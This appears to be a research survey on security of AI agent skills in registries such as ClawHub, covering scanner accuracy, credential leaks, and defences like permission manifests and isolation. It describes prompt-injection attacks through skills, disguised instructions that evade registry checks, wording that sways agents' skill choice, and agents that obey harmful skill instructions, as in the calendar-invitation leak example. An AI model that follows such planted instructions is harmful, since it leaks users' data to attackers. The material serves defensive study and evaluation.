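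Snyk says its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 popular ones. The detection rate is partly circular because the same scanner chose which skills the staff reviewed. A scanner that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless skills would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 100 of them. Across ClawHub's 48,682 skills in March, that error rate would mean nearly 1,500 false alarms. In *MalSkillBench*'s independent test, mostly on artificially generated skills, Snyk's scanner caught 28.7% of the malicious ones.

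Snyk's February post reports that 10.9% of ClawHub skills had passwords or keys written directly into them. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later account of the same scan by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, gives 0.7%. The 10.9% figure is identical to the one for suspicious downloads, so someone may have copied it into the wrong row.

Snyk uses the post to promote several of its products. The post's list of named malicious skills is still useful because other people can check them, but its percentages need more caution.

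### Leaked passwords and keys

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a random tenth of SkillsMP's catalogue, 17,022 skills. Searches of the skills' text and code produced 3,156 candidates. The team ran each candidate with Claude Code and fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hidden instruction to reveal the credentials. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

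The researchers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1%. Of these, 437 leaked by mistake and 83 were malicious. One malicious skill, weather-data-fetcher, offered forecasts while sending the user's credential file to an attacker. The most common mistake was forgetting to remove a line that printed a password or token during testing, which puts the secret in the model's context.

Li and colleagues looked for the same mistake on ClawHub and found far less of it. They confirmed 22 cases and estimated about 125 more, which together would be 0.3% of the registry. Chen and colleagues found this type of leak in 352 skills, or 2.1% of their sample. The two teams studied different registries, but their methods probably explain part of the difference too. Chen and colleagues ran the skills, so they could see secrets that appear only when a program is running, whereas Li and colleagues read the code.

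Users could respond to an advisory by installing a version without the faulty line, but an author who has published a key has to cancel it, which makes every copy of it useless at once. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, authors removed most of the keys written into their skills, but the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies.

### Mistakes in authors' own code

Li and colleagues studied honest mistakes rather than malice across all of ClawHub. Their screening tool checked for outdated libraries, unsafe code, risky installation commands and printed secrets. Two researchers spent about two person-months labelling the results, including all 3,428 cases that the four main detectors flagged.

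To find unsafe code, the tool traced whether text supplied by an agent could reach a point where the skill would run it as a command or program. It flagged 848 skills, and the researchers confirmed 315. Most of the rejected cases were errors in the automated analysis. In others, the dangerous value came from the computer's owner instead of the agent, or the code was only a test or an example.

A second researcher labelled all 848 cases independently. The two agreed moderately well, scoring 0.645 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They mainly disagreed about whether the agent or the computer's owner would set a particular value. The count also leaves out some flaws because the tool skipped two kinds of JavaScript file and did not cover shell scripts, which 14.1% of skills include. Checking the skipped JavaScript files added 32 skills, for a total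 of 347.

One of the confirmed flaws was in a skill for reading e-books. The skill sends excerpts from a book to a language model, asks for a short Python program that finds the chapters, and runs whatever the model returns. An attacker could hide an instruction in the book's text so that the model adds harmful code to the program. If the program fails, the skill sends the error to the model and tries again up to three times, which gives the attacker more chances.

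Authors who had published at least three skills had 21% lower odds of having one flagged for unsafe code, after allowing for the amount of code and other differences. Experience may help a little, but the effect is too small to justify trusting everything an established author publishes.

### Why 26.1%, 0.16% and 0.65% can all be right

The three best-known figures come from these divisions:

- 8,126 ÷ 31,132 = 26.1% of skills with at least one warning sign
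- 157 ÷ 98,380 = 0.16% with confirmed malicious behaviour
- 315 ÷ 48,682 = 0.65% with a confirmed flaw that could run an attacker's code

In a registry of 10,000 skills where all three rates held, a scanner would flag 2,610 skills, while 16 skills would be malicious and 65 would have the code flaw. The malicious and flawed skills would not overlap, because Li and colleagues counted only honest mistakes. Even if the scanner flagged all 81 of them, it would have flagged the other 2,529 for something else, such as a library without a fixed version.

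| Study | Skills scanned | Flagged | Confirmed | Confirmed share | What the researchers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 8,126 | 23 of the 87 riskiest | At least 0.07% | Malice |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 | 157 | 0.16% | Malice |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 2,473 | 627 | 0.95% | Malice |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 534 critical | 76 | 1.9% | Malice |
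| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 | 3,156 | 520 | 3.1% | Leaked credentials, honest or malicious |
| Li and colleagues | 48,682 | 848 | 315 | 0.65% | Honest flaws that can run code |

The share of alarms that were confirmed on checking ranged from 3.7% for Liu, Chen and colleagues to 37.1% for Li and colleagues' code scan. One team's rate is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many of another team's alarms are real.

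Li and colleagues' search for risky installation commands produced many false alarms. Their patterns matched text in 3,440 SKILL.md files, but they estimated that only about 910 contained a risky instruction. One pattern, meant to catch instructions that expose a secret, produced 2,232 of the matches, mostly from placeholders and security warnings to users.

### Libraries with known flaws

Many skills use libraries with published flaws (CVEs), but agents can rarely trigger them. Li and colleagues determined exact library versions for 3,128 skills, and 49.6% of these used at least one version with a CVE. The agent's input could reach the vulnerable part of the library in only 47 skills, or 3.0% of the 1,555 affected and 0.1% of the registry.

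In three of the tested cases, the flaw was in an image library function that the skills never called. Other skills listed a library but didn't use it. Even among the 47, fifteen would leak a password only if the user kept a particular file of logins on the computer. A registry that sent a warning about every affected skill would send 33 warnings for each skill an agent could exploit.

Drupal's coverage excludes external libraries, and these results suggest that this exclusion is a smaller problem for skills than it first appears. But the results don't cover libraries that attackers have deliberately corrupted, and most skills don't declare their libraries in a form the scan could read.

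The outdated versions were usually avoidable. Of the affected skills, 78.3% had a publicly known flaw on the day they were published. These flaws had typically been public for 676 days, and a fixed version was nearly always available. Much of the problem came from copying. One author had put the same 127-line list of libraries into 40 skills, and that list accounted for 1,092 of the 1,350 vulnerable Python library versions that authors had specified exactly.

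Six months later, 88.7% of the library problems Li and colleagues could recheck were still there, and skill authors had fixed only 1.7%. Authors had published new versions of more than half of these skills in the meantime, but public notices about the libraries had not led them to update those libraries. A notice about the skill itself, sent directly to its author, might work better.

### Skills that depend on other skills

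A skill can also inherit problems from other skills. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.43 million skills from SkillsMP in June 2026. Of these, 36.6% depended on a software package, another skill or an outside service, but only 1.4% had a field that could list such dependencies. The rest mentioned them in ordinary text or in code. The study's tool read both. On 500 skills labelled by hand, it found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were real.

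The chains can be long. A skill called windows-95-web-designer names three other skills and no software packages, but following the links leads to 1,754 packages that someone who read only the first skill would not know about.

The team also searched these chains for risky patterns. They found 6,097 skills connected to instructions that download and run outside code, 3,888 of them only through another skill. Jia and colleagues treat such matches as reasons to look closer, not as confirmed flaws.

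Jia and colleagues confirmed that old attacks can persist through copies. Snyk had named the skill clawhub1 as malicious in February, but they found copies of it in someone else's GitHub repository, where other skills could still depend on it. They also found a skill that still referred to postmark-mcp. Removing the original listings had not removed the copies or the reference.

An advisory for a skill would therefore have to identify copies and the skills that depend on them. Names alone would not be enough, because 58.7% of the skills shared a name with at least one other. This is easier in Drupal because each module has one official project page and Composer records which modules a site has installed, including those that other modules need.

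### What happened when an agent ran the skills

Li and colleagues also attacked 40 flagged cases to find out which flaws were reachable. They fed harmless test commands directly to each case in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The attacks worked on 21 of the 22 flaws in authors' own code, three of the four printed secrets and none of the 14 library flaws. This shows that flaws in authors' own code are usually easy to exploit once an attacker's text reaches them. However, 21 out of 22 isn't an estimate for the whole registry, because they chose many of the cases to cover different kinds of flaw.

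In a test of 200 skills chosen at random from those flagged for unsafe code, the agent, gpt-4o-mini, read outside content with a command hidden in one field. In some trials, the content also told the agent to copy the field unchanged. The command ran with 97 of the skills (48.5%).

The table separates the skills whose flaw the researchers had confirmed from those they had dismissed as false alarms.

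| What happened | Confirmed flaw | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The command ran through the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 |
| The command ran some other way | 31 | 56 |
| The text reached the suspect code, but a library was missing | 13 | 5 |
| A check inside the skill blocked the attack | 3 | 15 |
| The text never reached the suspect code | 13 | 54 |
| Total | 70 | 130 |

More than half of the successful attacks involved skills without a confirmed flaw. In 95 of the 97 cases, the agent copied the attacker's text into its own command line without protecting it, and the shell ran the command before the skill started, as in the travel-approval email example.

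Of the 97 attacks, 92 worked again when repeated with a tool that uses a shell, but only ten worked with one that starts programs directly. All ten involved skills with confirmed flaws, and they give the 5.0% figure (10 ÷ 200).

That figure understates the danger of a confirmed flaw because it includes the 130 false alarms. Among skills with a confirmed flaw, the rate was 10 of 70, or 14%. It could have been as high as 23 of 70, or 33%, if the 13 skills with a missing library had been fully installed.

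A current model would probably give different percentages, but the shell would behave the same way with any model.

### No comparable rate for Drupal modules

None of these scans covered Drupal modules, so they can't show whether skills have more flaws than modules. Li and colleagues compare their results with npm.

Drupal's advisory counts are a poor substitute for a scan. Dividing the 256 advisories from June to October 2026 by the 55,847 listed modules gives 0.46%, which looks close to the 0.65% for ClawHub. But several advisories can concern one module, many modules have no advisory coverage, and an advisory appears only after somebody has found and reported a flaw. Li and colleagues instead checked every skill their tools could read for particular flaws.

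The denominators also differ, because all Drupal modules are software while most ClawHub skills contain only text. Dividing the 315 flawed skills by the 21,580 that contain executable code raises the rate to 1.5%. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to scan Drupal's modules for the same types of flaw, check the results by hand and count each module once.

### What an advisory could fix

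Li and colleagues confirmed at least one problem in each of 381 skills, counting unsafe code, reachable library flaws and printed secrets. Six months later, 83% of them were still on ClawHub. Together they had 529,181 downloads, though automated copying inflates that number. The researchers recommend that registries publish advisories for those still listed, starting with the flaws that are easiest to reach.

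Drupal's process would help most in these cases. The author of the e-book skill, for example, could change it so that it no longer runs code a model writes after reading a stranger's text, and the registry could publish an advisory so that users install the corrected version. Since many skills are near-identical copies, the registry would also need to find the copies and contact their authors.

If skill authors had corrected every flawed skill in the live test, they would have prevented at most about ten of the 97 successful attacks. Changing the agent's tool stopped 82 without any change to the skills. Developers of host applications would have to make that change, but a single update would protect users of every skill. The update might break skills whose instructions rely on shell features, so developers would need to test it and perhaps allow exceptions.

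Some problems are better handled before publication. Li and colleagues' scanner reported 202 cases of an installation section containing a command that downloads a file and immediately runs it, and 192 of those reports were correct. ClawHub already restricts such commands, and a check this accurate could hold a new release until its author changed the instructions, so users wouldn't have to read an advisory about it later.

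## Experiments on screening and restricting skills

In independent tests, scanners for agent skills have missed many malicious skills, raised many false alarms, or both. In one experiment, limiting what skills could do nearly halved successful attacks, with a modest loss of usefulness. It didn't stop attacks that needed only the permissions a skill already had. Drupal neither scans modules this way nor limits what they can do.

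### Detection and false alarms

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined public collections into a test set of 9,740 skills, 7,505 of them malicious. They trained simple text classifiers on some of the collections and tested them on others, which contained 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills. They also ran three existing scanners, including Bhardwaj's SkillFortify, on the same skills.

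The last two columns of the table apply the results to an imaginary registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. That 1% share is close to the 0.95% that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious on ClawHub.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Caught out of 100 | False alarms out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% | 96 | 6,178 |
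| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | 25 | 4,940 |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% | 2 or 3 | 109 |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0% | 0.55% | 0 | 54 |

Checking the classifier's false alarms by hand would take more than 1,500 hours at 15 minutes each. It wrongly flagged only 9.4% of harmless skills when the test skills came from the collections it had trained on. It seems to have learned how those collections were written and to have treated unfamiliar styles as a sign of malice. A registry should be wary of a scanner whose developer tested it only on skills from its training collections.

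The scanners' detection rates were low partly because of how they were tested. Wang and colleagues gave every detector only the skill's main instruction file, so a scanner couldn't find malware in an accompanying script. They also switched off SkillSpector's language model. On ClawHub, where SkillSpector uses a language model, it flags almost half of all skills.

*MalSkillBench* generated thousands of malicious skills and kept only those whose harmful behaviour occurred when a real coding agent ran them in a sandbox. It then tested 12 detection tools. The best scanner designed for skills found 98.4% of attacks in code, but its detection rate fell sharply when the attack was in natural-language instructions. Some general-purpose security tools flagged almost every skill, including, in one case, 3,979 of 4,000 harmless ones. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom overall but at the top when only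 malicious skills from real registries were counted. Most of those came from a single campaign, so a scanner can score well by recognising an attack that is already known.

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which ones raised a concern that a person should look into, whether or not the skill's author seemed malicious.

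| ClawHub scanner | Concerning skills flagged | Acceptable skills wrongly flagged | Flags the reviewers upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Code and text patterns | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

The language model found the most but still missed almost two in five concerning skills. These rates are estimates for the 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to archived copies, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

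### An audit by several agents

Most scanners check one skill at a time. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses several AI agents to audit a skill and also considers which other skills it might be used with. The agents check for known malicious patterns and risky libraries, then compare the skill's documented capabilities with what its code does. If a skill is documented as only reading a calendar but its code can also delete files, SkillProbe reports a mismatch. It then looks for dangerous combinations, such as a skill that brings in untrusted text and another that runs text as a command.

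Guo and colleagues used SkillProbe to audit 2,500 ClawHub skills and report that more than 90% of the popular ones failed. SkillProbe blocks a skill if any check in its opening stage flags it, so adding checks can only increase the number of failures, and a skill that fails isn't necessarily dangerous. Snyk, by contrast, found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. The two teams looked at different registries, but the gap is wide enough that a registry should have people check a sample of SkillProbe's failures before using the tool to block anything.

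### Scanners rarely agree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of ClawHub's three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but in 81.9% of those cases only one did. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged, which is only slightly better than chance.

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. Of the skills that ClawHub's final verdict rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Of those rated suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector flagged 75.3%. The explanation is plausible, since VirusTotal looks for malware in files and SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive powers. However, the researchers work for OpenClaw, which runs the registry, and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.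 ClawHub's verdicts also came from a language model that was given the scanners' results, so they can't establish which scanner was right.

Some apparent disagreements between scanners could come from different names for the same problem. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by translating four scanners' reports on 386 skills into a common set of categories. Even then, 79.9% of the kinds of attack or weakness found in each skill were reported by only one scanner. For example, a skill for sending voice messages put an access token (a kind of password) in a command. Snyk's scanner rated this a high-severity problem and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector passed the skill but reported missing warnings to users, and the other two scanners passed it without mentioning the token.

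The choice of scanner can also change how safe a registry looks. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner failed 16.74% of skills, a much lower share than the other scanners did.

A registry that blocked every skill flagged by any scanner would also block every skill flagged by mistake. If ClawHub blocked only the skills that all three scanners had flagged, it would block 468 and let through the other 35,132 that at least one had flagged. A clean result from every scanner isn't conclusive either, since Xiong and Zhang's reviewers found a concern in about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

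### Wording that wins searches and persuades agents

An attacker also needs agents to find and choose a harmful skill. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) measured how strongly wording affects both steps.

To test how added text affects search, the researchers copied 100 ClawHub skills and added a short text to the end of each copy's SKILL.md. They used an OpenAI model to score how closely each version matched a search term such as "travel". The altered copy scored higher than its own original in 86% of cases. This figure doesn't compare altered skills with their competitors, and it doesn't measure the effect of changing the description, which is in a different part of the file. When the researchers ranked each altered copy against the 20 leading skills in its category, it reached the top ten 80% of the time. An unaltered copy would probably do so about half the time.

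A formula modelled on ClawHub's, which also counts downloads, gave the original skills some protection. Altered copies with an average number of downloads still won 74% of comparisons with the originals. Copies of brand-new skills won 94% at launch, even with no downloads, but only 40% an hour later, after the originals had gained some downloads.

Saha and colleagues tested how a skill's description affects selection by offering an agent two skills that did the same job. The descriptions differed only in that one had an extra sentence praising or recommending the skill. Each of four models made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills, four kinds of extra sentence and five tasks per skill. On average, the models chose the skill with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the wording. The agent had only two options, so the effect could be smaller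 or larger when it has to choose from a long list.

Neither kind of alteration creates a flaw that an advisory could describe. A registry could reduce the effect by showing agents a description it writes from its own checks, as ClawHub does for people with its Skill Cards.

Saha and colleagues also inserted harmful instructions into skills and tested them on their own copy of ClawHub's checks. The checks flagged all 94 undisguised versions but rated about 32% of them suspicious rather than malicious, which would have left them available on ClawHub with a warning. When the researchers disguised the instructions, between 36.5% and 100% of the skills avoided a malicious rating, depending on the method. ClawHub changed its process in June, after the study appeared, so current rates may differ. Its policy of leaving suspicious skills available still matters, because even a correct warning protects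 only users who act on it.

### How often agents obey harmful skills

If a harmful skill gets past the registry, the model may still refuse to follow it. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark by Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, tests this by adding harmful instructions to 23 skills for work such as editing documents and handling payments, then giving agents ordinary tasks that use those skills. Of the 202 combinations of instruction and task, 76 include an instruction that no agent should ever follow. The other 126 include instructions that could be legitimate in some settings, such as sending a backup to an outside server.

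*SkillSecurer* (2026) summarises the results, in which the attacks succeeded 7–17% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and 57–83% with Google's Gemini models. A later attack method succeeded 89% of the time with GPT-5.2 on a 25-task subset. Even the lowest of these rates would be dangerous for an agent that uses skills many times a day.

All these models are several generations old, and there seem to be no published results on this benchmark for the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may refuse more often. But a refusal rate depends on the attacks in the test, and the instructions alone don't show whether a user's company has approved an outside backup server.

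### Permissions enforced while a skill runs

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a permission-based control that doesn't require anyone to judge the skill's author. Each skill comes with a manifest listing the permissions it needs, such as reading files or posting data to the web. An entry can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's confirmation. It can also set limits, such as allowing access only to the current project's folder.

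SkillGuard intercepts each tool call, works out which permission it needs and checks the manifest before allowing it. If a command runs a script, a separate model reads the script to find out what else it would do. This step can fail if the model misinterprets the script. In one test, a skill for editing Word documents told the agent to run a backup script that secretly sent the document to an attacker. The manifest didn't include permission to post data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

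The experiment used 50 test cases from Skill-Inject, each with two versions of the attack, one with an obviously harmful instruction and one with an instruction that blended into the skill. Every attack ran on three agents, with and without SkillGuard.

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
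| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard reduced the number of successful attacks from 108 to 58 out of 300. Only Codex completed fewer ordinary tasks, 32 of 41 instead of 40, probably because some manifests left out permissions the work needed. The agents used 24.7% more tokens on average. Codex took almost twice as long, while Claude Code got faster because it tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked an action. Claude Code's low attack success rates may partly reflect the small model it used, which sometimes failed to finish complicated tasks, including the attacker's.

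Pan and colleagues wrote the manifests themselves, based on the clean versions of the skills, so their test resembles an attack on an honest skill whose permissions somebody has already approved. A malicious author would write their own manifest and could ask for web access from the start. But the researchers automatically approved every request for a permission in the manifest, while a careful user might have refused some.

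SkillGuard couldn't stop attacks that used only the permissions in a skill's manifest. One skill had permission to send email, and a harmful instruction told the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Another attack had the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document it was allowed to edit. The researchers suggest limiting which web addresses a skill can contact, but this wouldn't prevent the document attack, because only the user knows what the document should say.

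### A calendar skill without network access

Suppose a company installs a skill that schedules meetings. The skill can read the calendar and write invitations, but it can't access the network or open other files. An employee asks the agent to arrange a project review, and the agent follows a harmful instruction in the skill.

1. The agent reads the notes attached to the week's other meetings, which the skill has permission to do.
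2. It creates the invitation, adds an outside address to the guest list and copies the notes into the description. The skill has permission to write invitations, so the host application allows this.
3. The calendar service emails the invitation to every guest, including the attacker.

The skill never connected to the network, but the notes left the company anyway because the calendar service has its own connection. Denying network access was still worthwhile because it kept the skill from downloading malware or sending the employee's other files to a server.

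The company could close this route by letting the skill invite colleagues without confirmation but requiring the employee to approve any invitation that includes an outside guest. An employee who sends 20 invitations a day, four of them to outside guests, would have to approve only those four. The confirmation would need to show the full guest list and description, since an employee who saw only the meeting's title would probably approve the invitation.

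The skill could still leak the notes to a colleague who shouldn't see them or fill the calendar with false meetings. The company could also forbid the skill from copying text between meetings, but then it couldn't reuse last month's agenda. Each added limit prevents an attack but usually also prevents some legitimate use.

### Isolation

A host application can also run a skill's scripts in a container or virtual machine that has only the files and connections the task needs. The operating system enforces these limits regardless of the skill's text or how the model interprets it. If a user's saved passwords aren't in the container, a script inside it can't read them.

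Pan and colleagues ran their tests in Docker containers to make the results reproducible, and *MalSkillBench* used containers to confirm that each skill's harmful behaviour occurred. Neither experiment was designed to measure how many attacks isolating skills in containers prevents or how many ordinary tasks it breaks. Isolation probably interferes little with a skill that converts images and much more with one that needs the user's email, files and browser.

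Isolating the scripts also does little if the agent stays outside the container with access to the user's accounts, because a harmful SKILL.md can direct the agent to misuse those accounts. Hosts can also make smaller changes, such as starting programs directly instead of through a shell, which in Li and colleagues' live test stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Pinned versions, signatures and renewed approval

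Bhardwaj's SkillFortify pins skills to particular versions by recording them in a lockfile, along with a trust score and the result of its analysis for each skill. In a test, it found a compatible set of versions for a network of 1,000 skills and dependencies in about 27 milliseconds, so pinning adds almost no delay. The test did not measure how many attacks pinning prevents.

Pinning a version protects existing users from harmful updates like the one to postmark-mcp, but it doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious or vulnerable. Users stay on that version until somebody changes the pin, so they still need advisories to know when to move to a new one.

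Signatures let a host check who published a skill and whether anyone has altered it since. Bhardwaj left signing for a later version of SkillFortify. According to Koc and colleagues, ClawHub had only proposed signing by June 2026. As with Drupal's signed releases, a valid signature wouldn't show that the code was safe.

A host could also ask users to approve a skill again when it changes. Asking only when the requested permissions change would have missed the postmark-mcp attack, because the package already had permission to send email. But users might stop reading the requests if they appeared after every edit. A sensible compromise would be to show what changed and ask only when the edit affects instructions, code or permissions, though researchers would need to test whether users notice a harmful line.

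Renewed approval can't help if the change happens on the developer's server. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that developers could change the software behind a skill after approval. Even repeated tests of the server could miss such a change, because the operator might behave well during them.

### What a formal proof can guarantee

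Formal analysis uses mathematics to prove that a program can't do certain things. SkillFortify assigns a skill one of four levels of access to each resource: none, read, write or admin. It then works out the most access the skill could ever use. Suppose the calendar skill declares write access to the calendar and none to the network. If the analysis finds that its code might open a network connection, the skill fails. Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes can't exceed its declared access, provided the analysis accurately models how the skill behaves. A separate proof covers skills while they run, but it requires a host that enforces the limits.

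The proof wouldn't have stopped the leak through the invitation, because the skill stayed within its declared access. It is also difficult to model how a language model will interpret instructions in ordinary English, where researchers found most of the problems in malicious skills.

In Bhardwaj's own test on 540 skills, SkillFortify caught about 93% of the malicious ones and raised no false alarms. Its much weaker result in Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests that its success as a detector depended on the test skills, but doesn't disprove the theorem, which concerns declared access and not malice. Bhardwaj also reports that the tool's information-flow tracing found no malicious skill that simple pattern matching had missed.

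### Should registries review more or hosts restrict more?

Guo and colleagues favour better review by registries. They argue that runtime defences act too late, after the agent has tried something harmful, and often miss attacks hidden deep in a skill's logic. A registry can remove a bad skill before anyone installs it, and one decision protects every user. It can also use information a host doesn't have, such as the publisher's history. In Koc and colleagues' data, 24.3% of the skills ClawHub called malicious had not set off any of the three scanners.

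Pan and colleagues favour restricting every skill, because a review can't anticipate everything an agent will do. A restriction also works when an honest author makes a mistake or a stranger's email contains a harmful instruction. It also covers skills that no registry has reviewed, such as those users copied from a colleague or a public repository.

Supporters of review can reply that a skill's permissions don't reveal its purpose. A skill that recommends products for a secret commission may need no unusual access, and the inbox-forwarding attack used a permission that every email skill needs. Users also tend to grant whatever a program requests, so a malicious author can ask for more access. Someone still has to decide whether a skill should get the access it requests.

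Supporters of restriction can answer that deciding which permissions a skill needs is easier than judging the whole skill. A reviewer may never find the harmful sentence in a long file, but can quickly see that a currency converter doesn't need to read email. If the reviewer refuses that permission, the harmful sentence can do much less damage. Restrictions also let reviewers concentrate on skills that can send messages, spend money or delete data.

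The experiments favor restriction as the default, since SkillGuard prevented many attacks that agents would otherwise have carried out, while scanners often failed on unfamiliar skills. But nobody has tested the two approaches on the same set of attacks. Researchers could run each attack with screening alone, restrictions alone and both together, using manifests written by the skills' own authors. If most of the remaining harm came from permissions that users had knowingly granted, registries would have a good reason to spend more on review.
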